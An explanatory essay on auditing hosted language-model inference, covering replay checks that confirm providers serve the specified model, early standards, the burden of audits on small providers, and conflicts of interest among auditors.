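Evaluators who test a model's abilities or safety through an API need to know which model they tested. Another researcher used several providers to repeat experiments from Arun Jose's 2025 paper on illegible reasoning. The providers' results differed widely, even where the stated precision appeared to be the same. Jose then conceded that badly run models had contaminated the paper's results.

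An evaluator can test an open-weight model without relying on a provider's hosted version by renting GPUs and running the published weights. With a hosted model, an auditor could replay samples of the evaluator's and customers' answers against the same specification to check that both got the same model.

A safety test of a model behind a filter doesn't apply to the same weights without the filter, so the specification has to cover filters too. Replay can't show whether the evaluator chose good questions and scored the answers fairly, so readers of the evaluator's report also have to trust the evaluator on both.

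### How far providers have adopted auditable inference

Some of the necessary software was available by late 2026: Karvonen and colleagues had released their vLLM integration, and EvalScope had added Moonshot's settings check to its general toolkit. The tests by Moonshot, MiniMax, OpenAI, OpenRouter and Artificial Analysis all check behaviour or settings, so a provider can do well on them without offering seeds that an auditor can replay.

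Standards were at an early stage. The proposal by Krishnan and colleagues was a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and that version expired on September 19, 2026. OpenRouter's five conditions for applicants don't mention hardware attestations, seeds or a shared sampling method. Some providers may offer these in private contracts, so public listing rules don't show how common they are.

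### Small providers and new optimisations

A small service needs as many audits as a large one, so audits are a greater burden for small companies. For a service with 10,000 requests a day, 3,000 daily audits are 30% of the traffic, and replaying them would add about 6% to 10% to the computing bill. An auditor could spread the checks over a month for small providers, but it would then catch cheaters later. Exempting small providers would give a large cheater a reason to split itself into many small ones.

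Audits could also slow useful improvements. Clark describes providers that constantly adjust their software to reduce costs, and notes that DeepInfra's 4-bit version of DeepSeek 3.1 performed about as well as its competitors' versions. A strict replay would flag that version if the provider had promised 8 bits, even if customers couldn't tell the difference. The provider could avoid this by publishing a new specification before making the change. Publishing takes time and shows competitors what the provider is doing, but it lets customers decide whether the lower price is worth it.

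### Who pays the auditor

Labs that test other providers also compete with them, so they have a reason to choose tests on which their own service does well. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, and its announcement *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes its own API alongside the test results. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Moonshot published half of the test questions so that others can check them. But the episode with the tool call IDs shows that a lab can favour itself without meaning to.

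OpenRouter depends on its providers for everything it sells. In 2025 it planned to show benchmark results privately to providers before removing any that performed badly. This lets an honest provider fix a bug or correct a faulty test before it loses customers, but customers may keep using a bad service in the meantime.

An auditor that a provider chooses and pays has an even stronger conflict of interest, because it can lose the client by being strict. A marketplace could instead charge all its providers a fee, assign auditors at random and pay them the same amount whatever they find. A second auditor could recheck some of the results, but for a closed model the lab has to give that auditor access to the weights, so it could still influence who checks the first auditor's work.
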